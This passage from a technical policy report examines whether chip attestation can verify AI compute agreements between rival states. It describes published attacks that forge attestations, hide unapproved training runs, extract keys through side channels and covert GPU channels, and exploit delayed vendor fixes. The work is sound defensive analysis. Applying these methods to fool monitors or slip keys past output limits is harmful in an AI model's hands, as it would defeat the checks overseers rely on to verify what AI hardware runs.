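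The other two numbers in the inequality are no easier to estimate. If a secret model gave the prover a decisive military advantage, the gain could exceed any penalty the verifier could impose. The advantage might even protect the prover from punishment. Cankaya also leaves open how much secret computing would matter.

Deterrence works less well for protecting the prover's secrets. A training run has to stay hidden for months, but a thief needs to succeed only once and keeps the copy even if the owner finds out. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND also reports that by 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had permanently leaked. A 95% chance of being caught might deter a cautious verifier from stealing the prover's weights, but if the verifier tried anyway, the prover would have a 5%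 chance of losing them without knowing whom to blame.

The two sides therefore need different levels of protection. The verifier can accept a system that misses some cheating, as long as it catches enough. The prover needs a system that prevents theft, for example by limiting how much data can leave the building, and RAND's SL5 remains the right standard for that.

### If AI finds the flaws

AI systems that search for security flaws could change these odds, and Cankaya already assumes that state attackers will have AI help. Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, so which side benefits depends largely on whether anyone can fix the flaws the tools find.

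A chip maker can often fix a firmware flaw by publishing an update, and the verifier can then reject attestations from servers that have not installed it. Flaws in the circuits are harder to fix. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that developers can replace a broken encryption method in software or firmware, but that this is "generally impractical in hardware". If an AI system found a flaw in the circuits, every installed chip might remain vulnerable until its owner replaced it.

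The finder also has to report the flaw before anyone can repair it. Academic researchers usually tell the chip maker, as those who built the interposers did. A state that planned to cheat would keep it secret, test it on its own machines and use it only when it mattered. The defenders would have to find the flaw themselves, and missing a single one could be enough to let the attacker in.

How well AI can find flaws in a chip also depends on access to the design. Anyone can use AI to search open-source programs, but much of the firmware in AI chips is secret. ANSSI says that trust in this firmware rests on the makers' documentation and on outside researchers, who sometimes have to test it without seeing how it works. A chip maker can give an AI system the complete source code and circuit designs, and a government able to compel the maker could do the same. In the example, this favours the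 chip maker's home state. Because access differs, an AI system's success with open-source software is only weak evidence of how well it would do against a chip. Better evidence would come from AI searches of real chip firmware and circuit designs, with a record of how many flaws they found and how many the maker could fix.

For chips already in data centres, better AI tools probably favour the attacker, because the circuits can no longer be changed and the prover can search for flaws in secret. That could change for a small, open component that both states examined with their best AI systems before manufacture. It would start with fewer flaws, and the states could correct those they found by changing the design instead of replacing millions of chips.

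## How does the hardware stand up to an attacker who can touch it?

The prover in the example can open its own servers, where the wiring between the CPU and its memory is one of the most exposed parts. The CPU encrypts everything it sends to memory, so someone who places an interposer between a memory module and its slot sees only ciphertext. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that defeated this protection without breaking the cipher. The attacks relied on the absence of two guarantees, which Intel dropped when it extended memory encryption from small enclaves to whole servers and which AMD's servers also lack.

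### What server memory encryption leaves out

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires both times. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes this behaviour in AMD's processors, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues report it for Intel's TDX in the poster *TEE.fail* (2026).

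Suppose a program stores a series of yes-or-no answers at one address, each overwriting the last. An observer records the ciphertexts 7F3A, C19E, 7F3A and 7F3A. The observer cannot decrypt any of them, but can tell that the first, third and fourth answers were the same and the second was different. If the observer learns from another source that the first answer was "yes", they know all four.

The same kind of comparison can reveal a secret key. Programs that sign messages often work through the key a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of precomputed values for each group of bits. An observer who recognises which value the program fetched learns those bits. With groups of four bits, there are 16 possible values, and 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit key. Careful programmers keep the timing of such code independent of the key, but that does not stop an observer who can recognise the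 values.

Server memory also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Suppose the two states have capped the computing allowed for a training run, and the approved software keeps a running total in memory so it can stop at the cap. The CPU tries to update the total from 50% of the cap to 60%. If the prover blocks that write, the old ciphertext stays in place. It was encrypted with the right key for that address, so it decrypts to 50% without any error. By doing this repeatedly, the prover could train far past the cap.

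Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls deterministic encryption the root cause of all three attacks published that year. It would be safer to treat deterministic encryption and the lack of replay protection as separate problems. A chip could hide repeated data by mixing a new random number into each encryption and storing that number beside the data, but an attacker could still put back an old ciphertext and its random number.

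Intel's original SGX, designed for ordinary PCs, closed both gaps. It kept a counter for each block of memory, raised the counter at every write and used it in the encryption. Repeated data therefore looked different each time, and old data failed the check because its counter was out of date. To stop an attacker from restoring the old counter as well, SGX protected the counters with further counters, up to one that never left the processor. The counters take up space, and a single read from memory can require several more reads to check the counters. This was tolerable for small enclaves, but Intel wanted to protect whole servers. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave up the older method to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

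### Signing keys from fully updated servers

Researchers published the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks in autumn 2025. Both worked on DDR4, the generation of memory before the current DDR5. WireTap recorded the memory traffic of an Intel SGX server and recovered a signing key. The attack took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 that could also redirect memory requests to the wrong address, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers used the device to replay a legitimate CVM's encrypted measurement while a modified CVM was starting, so AMD's security processor attested the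 modified one as genuine.

Keysight noted on 22 October 2025 that the two attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel TDX. Six days later, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the memory traffic of DDR5 servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. The device could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers used their control of the operating system to steer the data onto that channel. The prover in the example already controls the operating system, so this requirement should not reassure a verifier, though it might reassure a cloud customer.

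On Intel servers, SGX and TDX attestations depend on the same Intel-signed program, which holds a key that certifies the machine's other signing keys. The researchers extracted this key from a server with all of Intel's updates installed. With it, they could sign a report for any software, whether or not it had run in a TEE. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

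The result for AMD was narrower. The researchers recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a CVM on AMD's newest servers, but not the key AMD's chip uses to sign attestations. AMD's recently added Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the wires. The result still matters to a verifier, because its encrypted connection to the CVM depends on a private key held inside the CVM. A prover that stole this key could pose as the CVM.

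Protecting only the attestation keys better would not solve the problem. Secret Network, a blockchain system, gives every node the same master key and keeps it in an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. An AI company that used the same key to decrypt its weights on every server would run a similar risk.

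In the example, a single stolen Intel key would let the prover sign reports for any number of machines. But each Intel attestation includes an identifier for the platform, so a verifier with a list of the declared servers would notice if several reports came from the same one. The prover would therefore need a key from each server on which it wanted to cheat. The 100 hidden GPUs in the earlier example fit into 13 servers. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer, and three according to the account that Schneier quotes. Even at 15 minutes per server, one technician could collect all 13 keys in an afternoon. The prover could then send forged reports that the hidden GPUs were serving the approved model, so they would no longer stand out as the ones that sent no attestation.

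### Why a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU's protection

None of these attacks touched the GPU or extracted an NVIDIA key. They did not have to, because the GPU's report does not show which model the GPU is running or which server it is in. The verifier depends on the CPU's report for evidence about the model.

A prover who can forge the CPU's report can replace the CVM with an ordinary program. That program can get a report from a real GPU in another computer, pass it to the verifier, and do the work on an unprotected GPU. The verifier would accept NVIDIA's signature because a real NVIDIA chip produced it.

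Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE. A cheating prover could do much the same to serve or train an unapproved model while the verifier received valid-looking evidence from both chip makers.

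Binding each GPU's report to a particular server would stop the prover from using a report from a GPU elsewhere, but it would not restore the guarantee. The encrypted session between CPU and GPU protects data from everyone except the programs at its two ends. If the prover controls the program at the CPU's end, the prover has the session keys and can load any model, even onto a GPU that is correctly running in confidential mode. The prover can also read whatever passes through that program, including users' prompts.

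Forged reports also endanger secrets that other people send to the server. A key server that releases the decryption key for the weights after a successful check would give that key to the impostor. In a confidential evaluation, the verifier would send the impostor the secret test questions.

### DDRop and the missing writes

DDR5 uses a new format for memory commands, which made Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published another way to exploit the lack of freshness checks. Their device, DDRop, makes a memory module discard selected writes without the CPU receiving an error, so the CPU reads the old data as if it were current.

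The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten. That excludes assembly and research, but the researchers have published their designs, so a state would not have to repeat the research. DDRop is a small board that runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice than the equipment for TEE.fail, which was bulky and slowed the memory down. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else through software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first device to interfere with DDR5 traffic instead of only recording it, and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

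On Intel servers, the researchers attacked the tables that translate a CVM's addresses into physical memory locations. Only Intel's trusted firmware may change these tables, since otherwise the hypervisor could give one CVM access to another's memory. When the firmware tried to clear a new table, DDRop discarded the writes, so the table kept old contents the researchers had prepared. A CVM under their control could then reach any location in the server's memory.

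The damage this allowed depended on which of TDX's two integrity modes was in use. The default mode, logical integrity, tracks which memory belongs to protected machines but does not check its contents cryptographically. The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a check value that depends on the CVM's key, so one CVM cannot overwrite another's memory without detection. Neither mode provides freshness, because an old block still matches its old check value.

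| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another CVM's memory | Yes | No |
| Switch another CVM into debug mode | Yes, with a 50% chance per attempt | No |
| Forge the measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Yes | Yes |

Debug mode let the researchers copy the other CVM's memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data, and the CVM kept running with its attestation unchanged.

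Unlike the forgery in TEE.fail, forging a measurement doesn't require stealing a key. The researchers started a CVM with software they chose and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The Intel chip then signed the false measurement. Intel could in principle revoke a stolen key once someone discovered the theft, but here the signature comes from a genuine chip whose key is still secret. Hashes that software adds later during startup don't protect against this either, because the attacker's program runs first and can add whichever hashes the verifier expects.

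For a cloud customer, the stronger mode is an improvement because it protects a running CVM from an attacker's CVM on the same machine. It does much less for the verifier. The prover starts its own CVMs, so the only attack it needs is the one that still works in the stronger mode, forging the measurement. The verifier's test questions would not be safe either, because the verifier would check the forged measurement, find the expected value and send the questions to the prover's program.

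On AMD, De Meulemeester and colleagues show that DDRop can make an SEV-SNP machine continue with old data, even if the software inside has no bugs. They report forged attestations only for TDX, but that does not show that a verifier is safe with AMD. SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, and Battering RAM had already forged its attestation on DDR4.

Fitting one device in each of the 13 servers that hold the hidden GPUs would cost the prover about $2,100 in parts, far less than the price of one of the GPUs.

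### What Intel and AMD have done about it

The table compares the four attacks. All of them assume that the attacker also controls the server's ordinary software, as the prover does.

| Attack | Physical access | Cost | Property broken | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 server, under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, through deterministic encryption | Intel: out of scope |
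| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 server, device stays installed | About $50 | Freshness and integrity | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 server, about 15 minutes | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, through deterministic encryption | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 server, brief visit, device stays installed | $159 in parts | Freshness | Researchers warned both in advance; both already excluded attacks of this kind |

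Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives this exclusion as the reason AMD plans no mitigation for another attack, which several of the DDRop researchers had reported. Intel did not assign TEE.fail an entry in the public register of security flaws.

For existing chips, the companies may have little else to offer. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update (an update to the low-level instructions inside a processor), so the weakness will remain for as long as the chips are in use. The physical attack that AMD fixed in December 2025 targeted the firmware of its security processor, which AMD could replace. In November 2026, AMD announced a version of its Versal chips that resists physical tampering (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection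 from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these are a separate product line from its server CPUs.

Among customers, blockchain networks took the attacks most seriously. Some had let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine was. Their position is closer to the verifier's than an ordinary cloud customer's is, because strangers own the machines and may profit from cheating. The WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret that protects the network's data. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

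Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, uses the term "physical-access gap" for the lack of evidence about who can reach a machine. Blockchain networks can deal with this gap by admitting only operators they trust, or only machines in large cloud companies' data centres, but the verifier cannot choose its operator.

### When the prover employs the guards

For most customers, the physical security at a large cloud company is reasonable protection against these attacks. The Ritual engineer lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider could not easily get in with an interposer, and the company would lose a lot of business if customers learned that an employee had used one.

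The guards at the prover's data centre work for the prover, so they would let in a technician with an interposer and could not be relied on to admit the verifier's inspectors. The prover could also edit its camera recordings and entry logs, or never record the technician's visit. A locked rack doesn't protect the verifier if only the prover has the key. Some people in the prover's organisation would have to know about the cheating, and one of them might talk, but an attack that takes minutes per server requires very few people.

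The two states could agree to guard the servers together. The verifier might install its own cameras, and each rack might have two locks, with each state holding the key to one. If the verifier can trust its cameras, it has some evidence that nobody has opened a server since monitoring began, which is more useful against some attacks than others.

DDRop would become harder to use, because the device has to stay in the server while the false CVM is running. An inspector who opened the server could look for an extra board between a memory module and its slot. The prover might then hide the circuit inside a memory module. De Meulemeester and colleagues list modified modules among the ways an attacker could get the device into a server. The inspectors would then have to supply the modules themselves, or take some away at random to examine.

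Joint guarding protects less against TEE.fail, which requires physical access only once. The prover may have owned its servers for years before the agreement, and it could extract their keys and remove the attack equipment before the inspectors arrived. Nothing in the servers would look unusual, and the keys would still work after both sides had locked the racks.

Giving every server a new identity once it is under joint guard could deal with keys stolen earlier. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that the machine is in its custody. Resetting the server changes its identifier and invalidates the old statement, so forged reports under the old identity fail the check. In the example, the verifier couldn't trust the prover's signature, but inspectors from both states could sign instead after watching the reset. When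 the Ritual engineer described the scheme, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

From then on, the servers would need constant guarding. The prover's 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers. If each server needed one repair a year, technicians would open three or four servers a day, and each repair would last long enough for the 15-minute attack. Inspectors would have to watch every repair closely enough to tell a normal memory module from an altered one. If they missed 13 repairs in a year, the prover could have the keys for 13 servers, enough to hold the 100 GPUs.

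Joint guarding also exposes the prover's servers to the verifier's staff, who could bring their own interposer. An interposer is of little use without control of the server's software, so the inspectors would also need help from an insider or a separate way into the prover's network. Even so, a prover with valuable weights would probably want to search the inspectors and watch them whenever a server was open.

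## How does it stand up to an attacker who controls only the software?

Guards and locked racks don't protect against an attack that runs entirely in software. The prover's administrators can log in from anywhere, and they control the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware. Chip makers sell confidential computing as a defence against these people, so a successful software attack counts more heavily against the products than an interposer does. Most of the recent evidence concerns AMD's SEV-SNP. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five software attacks that break it.

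### AMD's security processor and the network around it

On AMD's chips, the security processor measures each CVM, signs its attestations and sets up a table that records who owns each block of the server's memory. The hardware checks this table whenever a program or device uses memory, to stop the hypervisor from altering a CVM's data. But the table is stored in ordinary memory, so to fill it in, the security processor has to send the entries across the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects its cores, memory and devices.

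The right settings for this network depend on the motherboard and its devices, so AMD lets the startup firmware choose many of the settings. AMD also tells customers not to trust that firmware, and relies on the security processor to check the settings. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found a gap in the check. By modifying the startup firmware, the researchers could misroute the security processor's messages so that some of the table's entries never arrived. The security processor continued as if the table were complete. The researchers could then forge attestations and switch a running CVM into debug mode, which opened its memory to the hypervisor.

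AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop a later attack, Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes as corrupting the same network "yet again". (XCA is the ETH Zurich researchers' name for this family of attacks.) The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers diverted the table's entries to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the entries back to check them, and the card could return the values needed to pass the check. All 1,000 attempts to read and change a CVM's memory succeeded. In a second test, a malicious CVM obtained attestations that described a harmless one. Both tests worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding turned on.

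The other two attacks in the family require control of only the hypervisor. In BreakFAST, the hypervisor tricks the security processor into changing internal control settings that the hypervisor cannot change itself. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that the attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always worked. AMD (2026) warns that one of the two flaws behind it might also let an attacker run code on the security processor.

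Staleus makes the security processor bypass the CPU's caches, which often hold the latest version of the data. The security processor then uses old copies from memory, much as the CPU does under DDRop, but the attacker changes a setting instead of installing a device. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, while AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says the attack depends on precise timing.

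| Attack | What the attacker must control | AMD server processors | Fix sent to server makers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | April 2026 |
| BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5; the first flaw also affects Zen 3 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | May 2026 |
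| Staleus (CVE-2025-54509) | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, startup firmware and a PCIe device | Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possible but untested | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026; full platform update due in December | November 2026 |

Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor design. The PCIe device that Mior requires would not be an obstacle in an AI server, which contains many such devices.

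If its servers had AMD processors, the prover could have started an unapproved program and obtained a genuine signature on the approved program's measurement. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so it would not have exposed this. The interposer attacks require a technician to visit each of the 13 servers that hold the hidden GPUs. The prover could repeat a software attack on all 1,250 servers without any visits, and the verifier's cameras would record nothing unusual.

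Giersfeld and colleagues argue that AMD should change the design as well as patch each flaw. The security processor acts with the highest privileges even when carrying out the hypervisor's requests, and untrusted software can influence where its messages go. Mior, published later, supports their view, as do two other flaws. SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* covers RMPocalypse, an attack from October 2025 that corrupted the same table because the security processor did not protect it properly during setup. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing check in the table's setup, though it gave that flaw a very low severity score.

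AMD's longer list of known flaws does not show that Intel's TDX is safer, because it may partly reflect how much easier AMD's chips are to study. AMD publishes much more of the relevant code. Schlüter and colleagues also considered studying Intel's defences against a misconfigured network, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. XCA does note that Staleus cannot work on TDX, which has no separate security processor of this kind.

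### Microcode, firmware and the version in the report

The security processor's attestation of a CVM is reliable only if the CPU is running code that AMD approved, including microcode, which the CPU should accept only with AMD's signature. In 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw in this signature check (CVE-2024-56161) that researchers at Google had found. According to the server maker MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, an attacker could use the flaw to load malicious microcode, which could cause a CVM to lose its SEV protection. The attack requires administrator rights on the server, which the prover has.

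AMD's fix was new microcode, plus new security firmware on some platforms. MiTAC Computing notes that once the owner has updated and restarted the server, the software in a CVM can confirm from the attestation report that the fix is in place. One of the strongest arguments for attestation is that a verifier can do the same, so a prover that refuses to install an update should not be able to hide it.

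AMD supports this by deriving the chip's signing key from its firmware version:

signing key = KDF(chip's secret seed, firmware version)

Here KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key. A chip with old firmware signs with a different key from an updated chip, so it cannot pass as updated just by reporting a newer version number. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the notice on Fabricked, lists the minimum security firmware version that a verifier should accept for each chip series. For the Zen 5 series, the minimum is version 5.

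The scheme depends on the seed staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how to extract it from EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server chip, using only software. Anyone with the seed can derive the key for every version and sign reports that appear to come from a fully updated chip, even though no such chip exists. Updating the real chip afterwards would not help, because the seed is part of the hardware.

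Not every fix shows up in the report, either. AMD's notice on Staleus lists no minimum version for attestation, and on 24 September 2026 AMD removed the minimum versions from its notice on BreakFAST. The same firmware packages fix both of these and Fabricked, but a verifier would need a definite answer from AMD before using Fabricked's minimum version for all three. AMD gave no reason for the removal, and one possibility is that the reported version does not reliably show whether the BreakFAST fix is active.

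### Leaks that leave the encryption intact

An attacker can often learn a secret without decrypting anything, by watching how a computer behaves while it uses the secret. These indirect leaks are called side channels.

Timing is the simplest side channel. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of its key is 1 than when it is 0, someone who can time each step learns the key. Performance counters, which engineers use to find slow code, provide finer detail by counting events such as multiplications and jumps. In the CounterSEVeillance attack, published in 2025, a malicious hypervisor read these counters after each instruction that a CVM on SEV-SNP executed. The researchers recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in under eight minutes.

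Changes in ciphertext also leak information to the hypervisor, as they do to an interposer, but the hypervisor can read the encrypted memory in software. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows that the hypervisor can also move a CVM's encrypted pages to other addresses, which helps it test guesses by comparing ciphertexts. Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it is optional, so a verifier should require it.

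According to AMD's summary, the PowerHooK attack recovered bytes of encryption keys from the processor's own power measurements. AMD replied that the attack exploits known weaknesses in a new way, and pointed to a supported SEV-SNP configuration as protection. That may satisfy a customer whose cloud company uses that configuration. In the example, however, the prover chooses the configuration, so the attestation would have to show that it chose this one.

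*SKYFALL*, made public in the same week as Mior, uses timing to read data that the CPU has left in its cache. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, the CPU loads part of the CVM's saved state before the failure and does not clear it as it usually would. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. They had modified its operating system to pause when the key was exposed, though they say a real attacker could reach this point by running the CVM one step at a time. The attack (CVE-2026-40671) exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of timing flaws disclosed in July 2025. If a prover recovered the private key behind the verifier's secure connection this way, it could pose as the CVM without forging an attestation.

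A chat service can also leak information if it sends each word of a language model's reply in a separate encrypted message as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but usually not the length, so a reply beginning "I cannot help" appears as messages of 1, 6 and 4 characters, each plus a constant. An observer can guess from these lengths that the model refused the request. Fixed lengths and sending times would help here too, but would make the service less responsive.

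The evidence on the GPU side is weaker. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a language model on one GPU and an attacker's program on another in the same server, with both GPUs exchanging data with the CPU's memory. The attacker's reads slowed down while the model was busy, and the length of the slowdown indicated the length of the reply. Estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For models that refuse briefly and answer at length, the attacker could also recognise refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy.

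The experiments used workstation and server cards from NVIDIA's Ada and Blackwell generations, without confidential mode. No public result appears to show the same attack working with that mode on. The attack also needed a model that constantly sends data to the CPU's memory. It failed on about a third of newly started models, and a typical commercial serving system, whose transfers came in bursts, leaked nothing measurable. Confidential mode still routes transfers through ordinary server memory, so it may not remove the channel. But a prover that controls the hypervisor hardly needs this attack, because it can observe the size and timing of those transfers directly.

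Song and colleagues' second experiment matters more for secrets inside a CVM. Two cooperating programs on separate GPUs used the slowdowns to communicate at 20 bits per second with almost no errors. Sending a 256-bit key at that rate would take 13 seconds, while sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years. If the method works in confidential mode, a program with a hidden flaw could pass keys to the prover no matter how strictly the two states limited its network output. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation among the unsolved problems of confidential AI.

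### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Some attacks alter data instead of reading it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in the neighbouring rows flip. Many GPUs have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. It can typically repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three or more flips may go undetected.

NVIDIA spent a year recommending error correction as the answer to Rowhammer on its GPUs, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). GPUThor, an attack published in September 2026, calls that advice into question. Amir reports that it targets workstation GPUs. Data-centre chips such as the H100 and B200 use HBM, a different kind of memory, so the attack does not show whether they are vulnerable.

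If a similar attack worked on HBM, someone could change a model's weights after the software had checked their hash, and the attestation would stay the same. Confidential mode should make this harder for the prover's administrators, because a GPU in that mode belongs to a single CVM and the GPU's firewall blocks the rest of the server. The danger would come from programs inside the CVM, which both states supply in a confidential evaluation. A reviewer might find it hard to tell code that hammers memory from ordinary, memory-heavy arithmetic.

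### How long repairs took

Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies in 2024. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some had no fix yet. The two figures aren't comparable, because the newer one covers all the companies' products. Counts are a poor guide in any case, because they rise when more people look for flaws, and one flaw that lets an attacker forge attestations matters more to a verifier than dozens that crash a driver.

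Severity scores can mislead too. AMD scored Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus 4.0, although their discoverers describe both as breaking SEV-SNP's main guarantees. The standard scoring method lowers the score of any attack that requires administrator rights. This makes sense for ordinary software, but confidential computing is meant to protect data from administrators.

AMD fixed most of the flaws reasonably quickly. The researchers reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025, and AMD sent server makers a fix for Zen 5 chips 61 days later and for Zen 4 chips 80 days later. The same updates fixed Fabricked and Staleus, which were reported in August and September. Another SEV-SNP flaw took longer to fix on some machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* dates the new microcode to July 2025, but the full platform update for one Zen 4 series to December. Server makers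 must then adapt each update to their own machines, and owners must install it and restart.

AMD also withheld the details until well after the fixes were ready. This is good practice for cloud customers, because it gives honest operators time to update before criminals learn of the flaw, but a verifier can't assume the operator is honest. AMD sent out the Fabricked fix for its Zen 4 chips on 15 December 2025 and published its notice 120 days later, on 14 April 2026. In that time the prover could have compared the old and new firmware for clues to the flaw, while the verifier had no public warning that the old version was unsafe. The secret training run on 100 GPUs would take 116 days, so it could have finished just before the notice came out.

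A state that finds a flaw by itself can exploit it for far longer than the 80 days AMD took to fix Staleus after it was reported. The Zen 4 chip on which XCA tested Staleus went on sale in November 2022, and the fix came in December 2025. If the weakness was there from the start, as seems likely for a setting built into the chip, the evidence was unreliable for three years, and a prover that knew of the flaw could have exploited it throughout.

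### Evidence signed before anyone knew

If a verifier has stored two years of valid attestations when researchers publish an attack like Mior, some of them may be forgeries. The verifier cannot tell which from the signatures, because the chip signed true and false reports with the same key. The Zen 5 chip in the Mior tests went on sale in October 2024, and the attack worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. Someone who knew of the flaw could therefore have forged any attestation that such a chip signed in the 22 months between its release and the August 2026 update.

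The verifier should then treat the old reports as unproven, but not as signs of cheating, since an honest prover would have produced the same ones. It would need evidence that did not pass through the flawed chip, such as power measurements or a repeat of some of the declared work. Repeating the work is possible only if the prover kept the inputs and outputs, so the agreement should require it to keep them. The agreement should also require the prover to send the verifier hashes of these records during the work, so that it could not rewrite them undetected after learning which reports were under suspicion.

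The verifier should also log when it sent each nonce and when it received the answer. Otherwise, a prover that learned of a flaw in 2026 could forge a report and present it as one from 2024, before it knew of the flaw.

For future reports, the two states could agree on a deadline, perhaps 30 days after a fix becomes available for a given server. After that, the verifier would reject any report from the older firmware and count the server as unattested. Every CVM would also have to restart with new keys, because any key stolen before the update would still work. For flaws like BreakFAST, a deadline would help only if the chip maker also provided a reliable way to see the fix in the report.

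The verifier should replace any test questions it sent to an affected server, since the prover may have read them. Both sides should change any passwords or encryption keys that the server held. New firmware is not enough for a chip whose secret seed may have leaked. The verifier would have to remove it from the list of accepted chips, and the prover would have to replace the chip or do without attestation on that server.

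## Can rival states trust the chip maker and its keys?

The attackers so far had to break into chips that the makers had tried to secure. If a chip maker helped the prover, most of that work would be unnecessary, because the maker creates the keys that verifiers accept as proof.

### Where the keys come from

In some designs, the maker burns a random secret number into the chip. In others, the chip generates its own secret, and the maker reads out and certifies the matching public key. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest thing to accept about TEEs.

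A chip maker could produce false evidence in three ways. If it kept a copy of a chip's secret, it could sign reports as that chip. It could also do without a chip by generating a new key on a laptop, using its certifying key to certify the new one as a processor's key, and signing a report containing the approved model's measurement. The verifier's checks would succeed because they test only whether the maker certified the key. Finally, the maker could sign firmware that makes a real chip report false measurements. Anyone who stole these keys, or could order the company to use them, could do the same.

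Outsiders cannot check how many copies of a secret exist. AMD presumably keeps each chip's secret, or something derived from it, because its online service can certify a chip's signing key for a new firmware version without access to the chip.

A forger who steals one server's key can impersonate only that server, but one who steals a certifying key can create any number of new identities. To exclude invented chips, the verifier could record each chip's public key when the prover installs the chip, and reject all other keys. Reports signed with a secret copied from a recorded chip would still pass. The verifier also needs a trustworthy list of firmware hashes, which the maker normally supplies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce this list together by simulating a compliant startup.

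### American chips or Chinese ones

If the two states are the United States and China, whom each has to trust depends on whose data centre is under inspection and who made its chips.

| Prover and chips | What the verifier must believe | What the prover must believe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with NVIDIA, Intel or AMD chips | American companies would refuse to sign false reports for Washington | Little, since the companies are its own |
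| China, with American chips | Little about the companies, since they are its own | The chips will not leak secrets or shut down on Washington's orders |
| China, with Huawei chips | Huawei would refuse to sign false reports for Beijing | Little, since the company is its own |

The verifier finds an attestation most convincing when the chip maker is based in the verifier's own country, while the prover feels safest when the maker is based in the prover's, so no American or Chinese company can satisfy both. If China were the prover and the maker were American, Beijing might also fear that Washington would have the maker revoke certificates so that honest servers looked suspicious.

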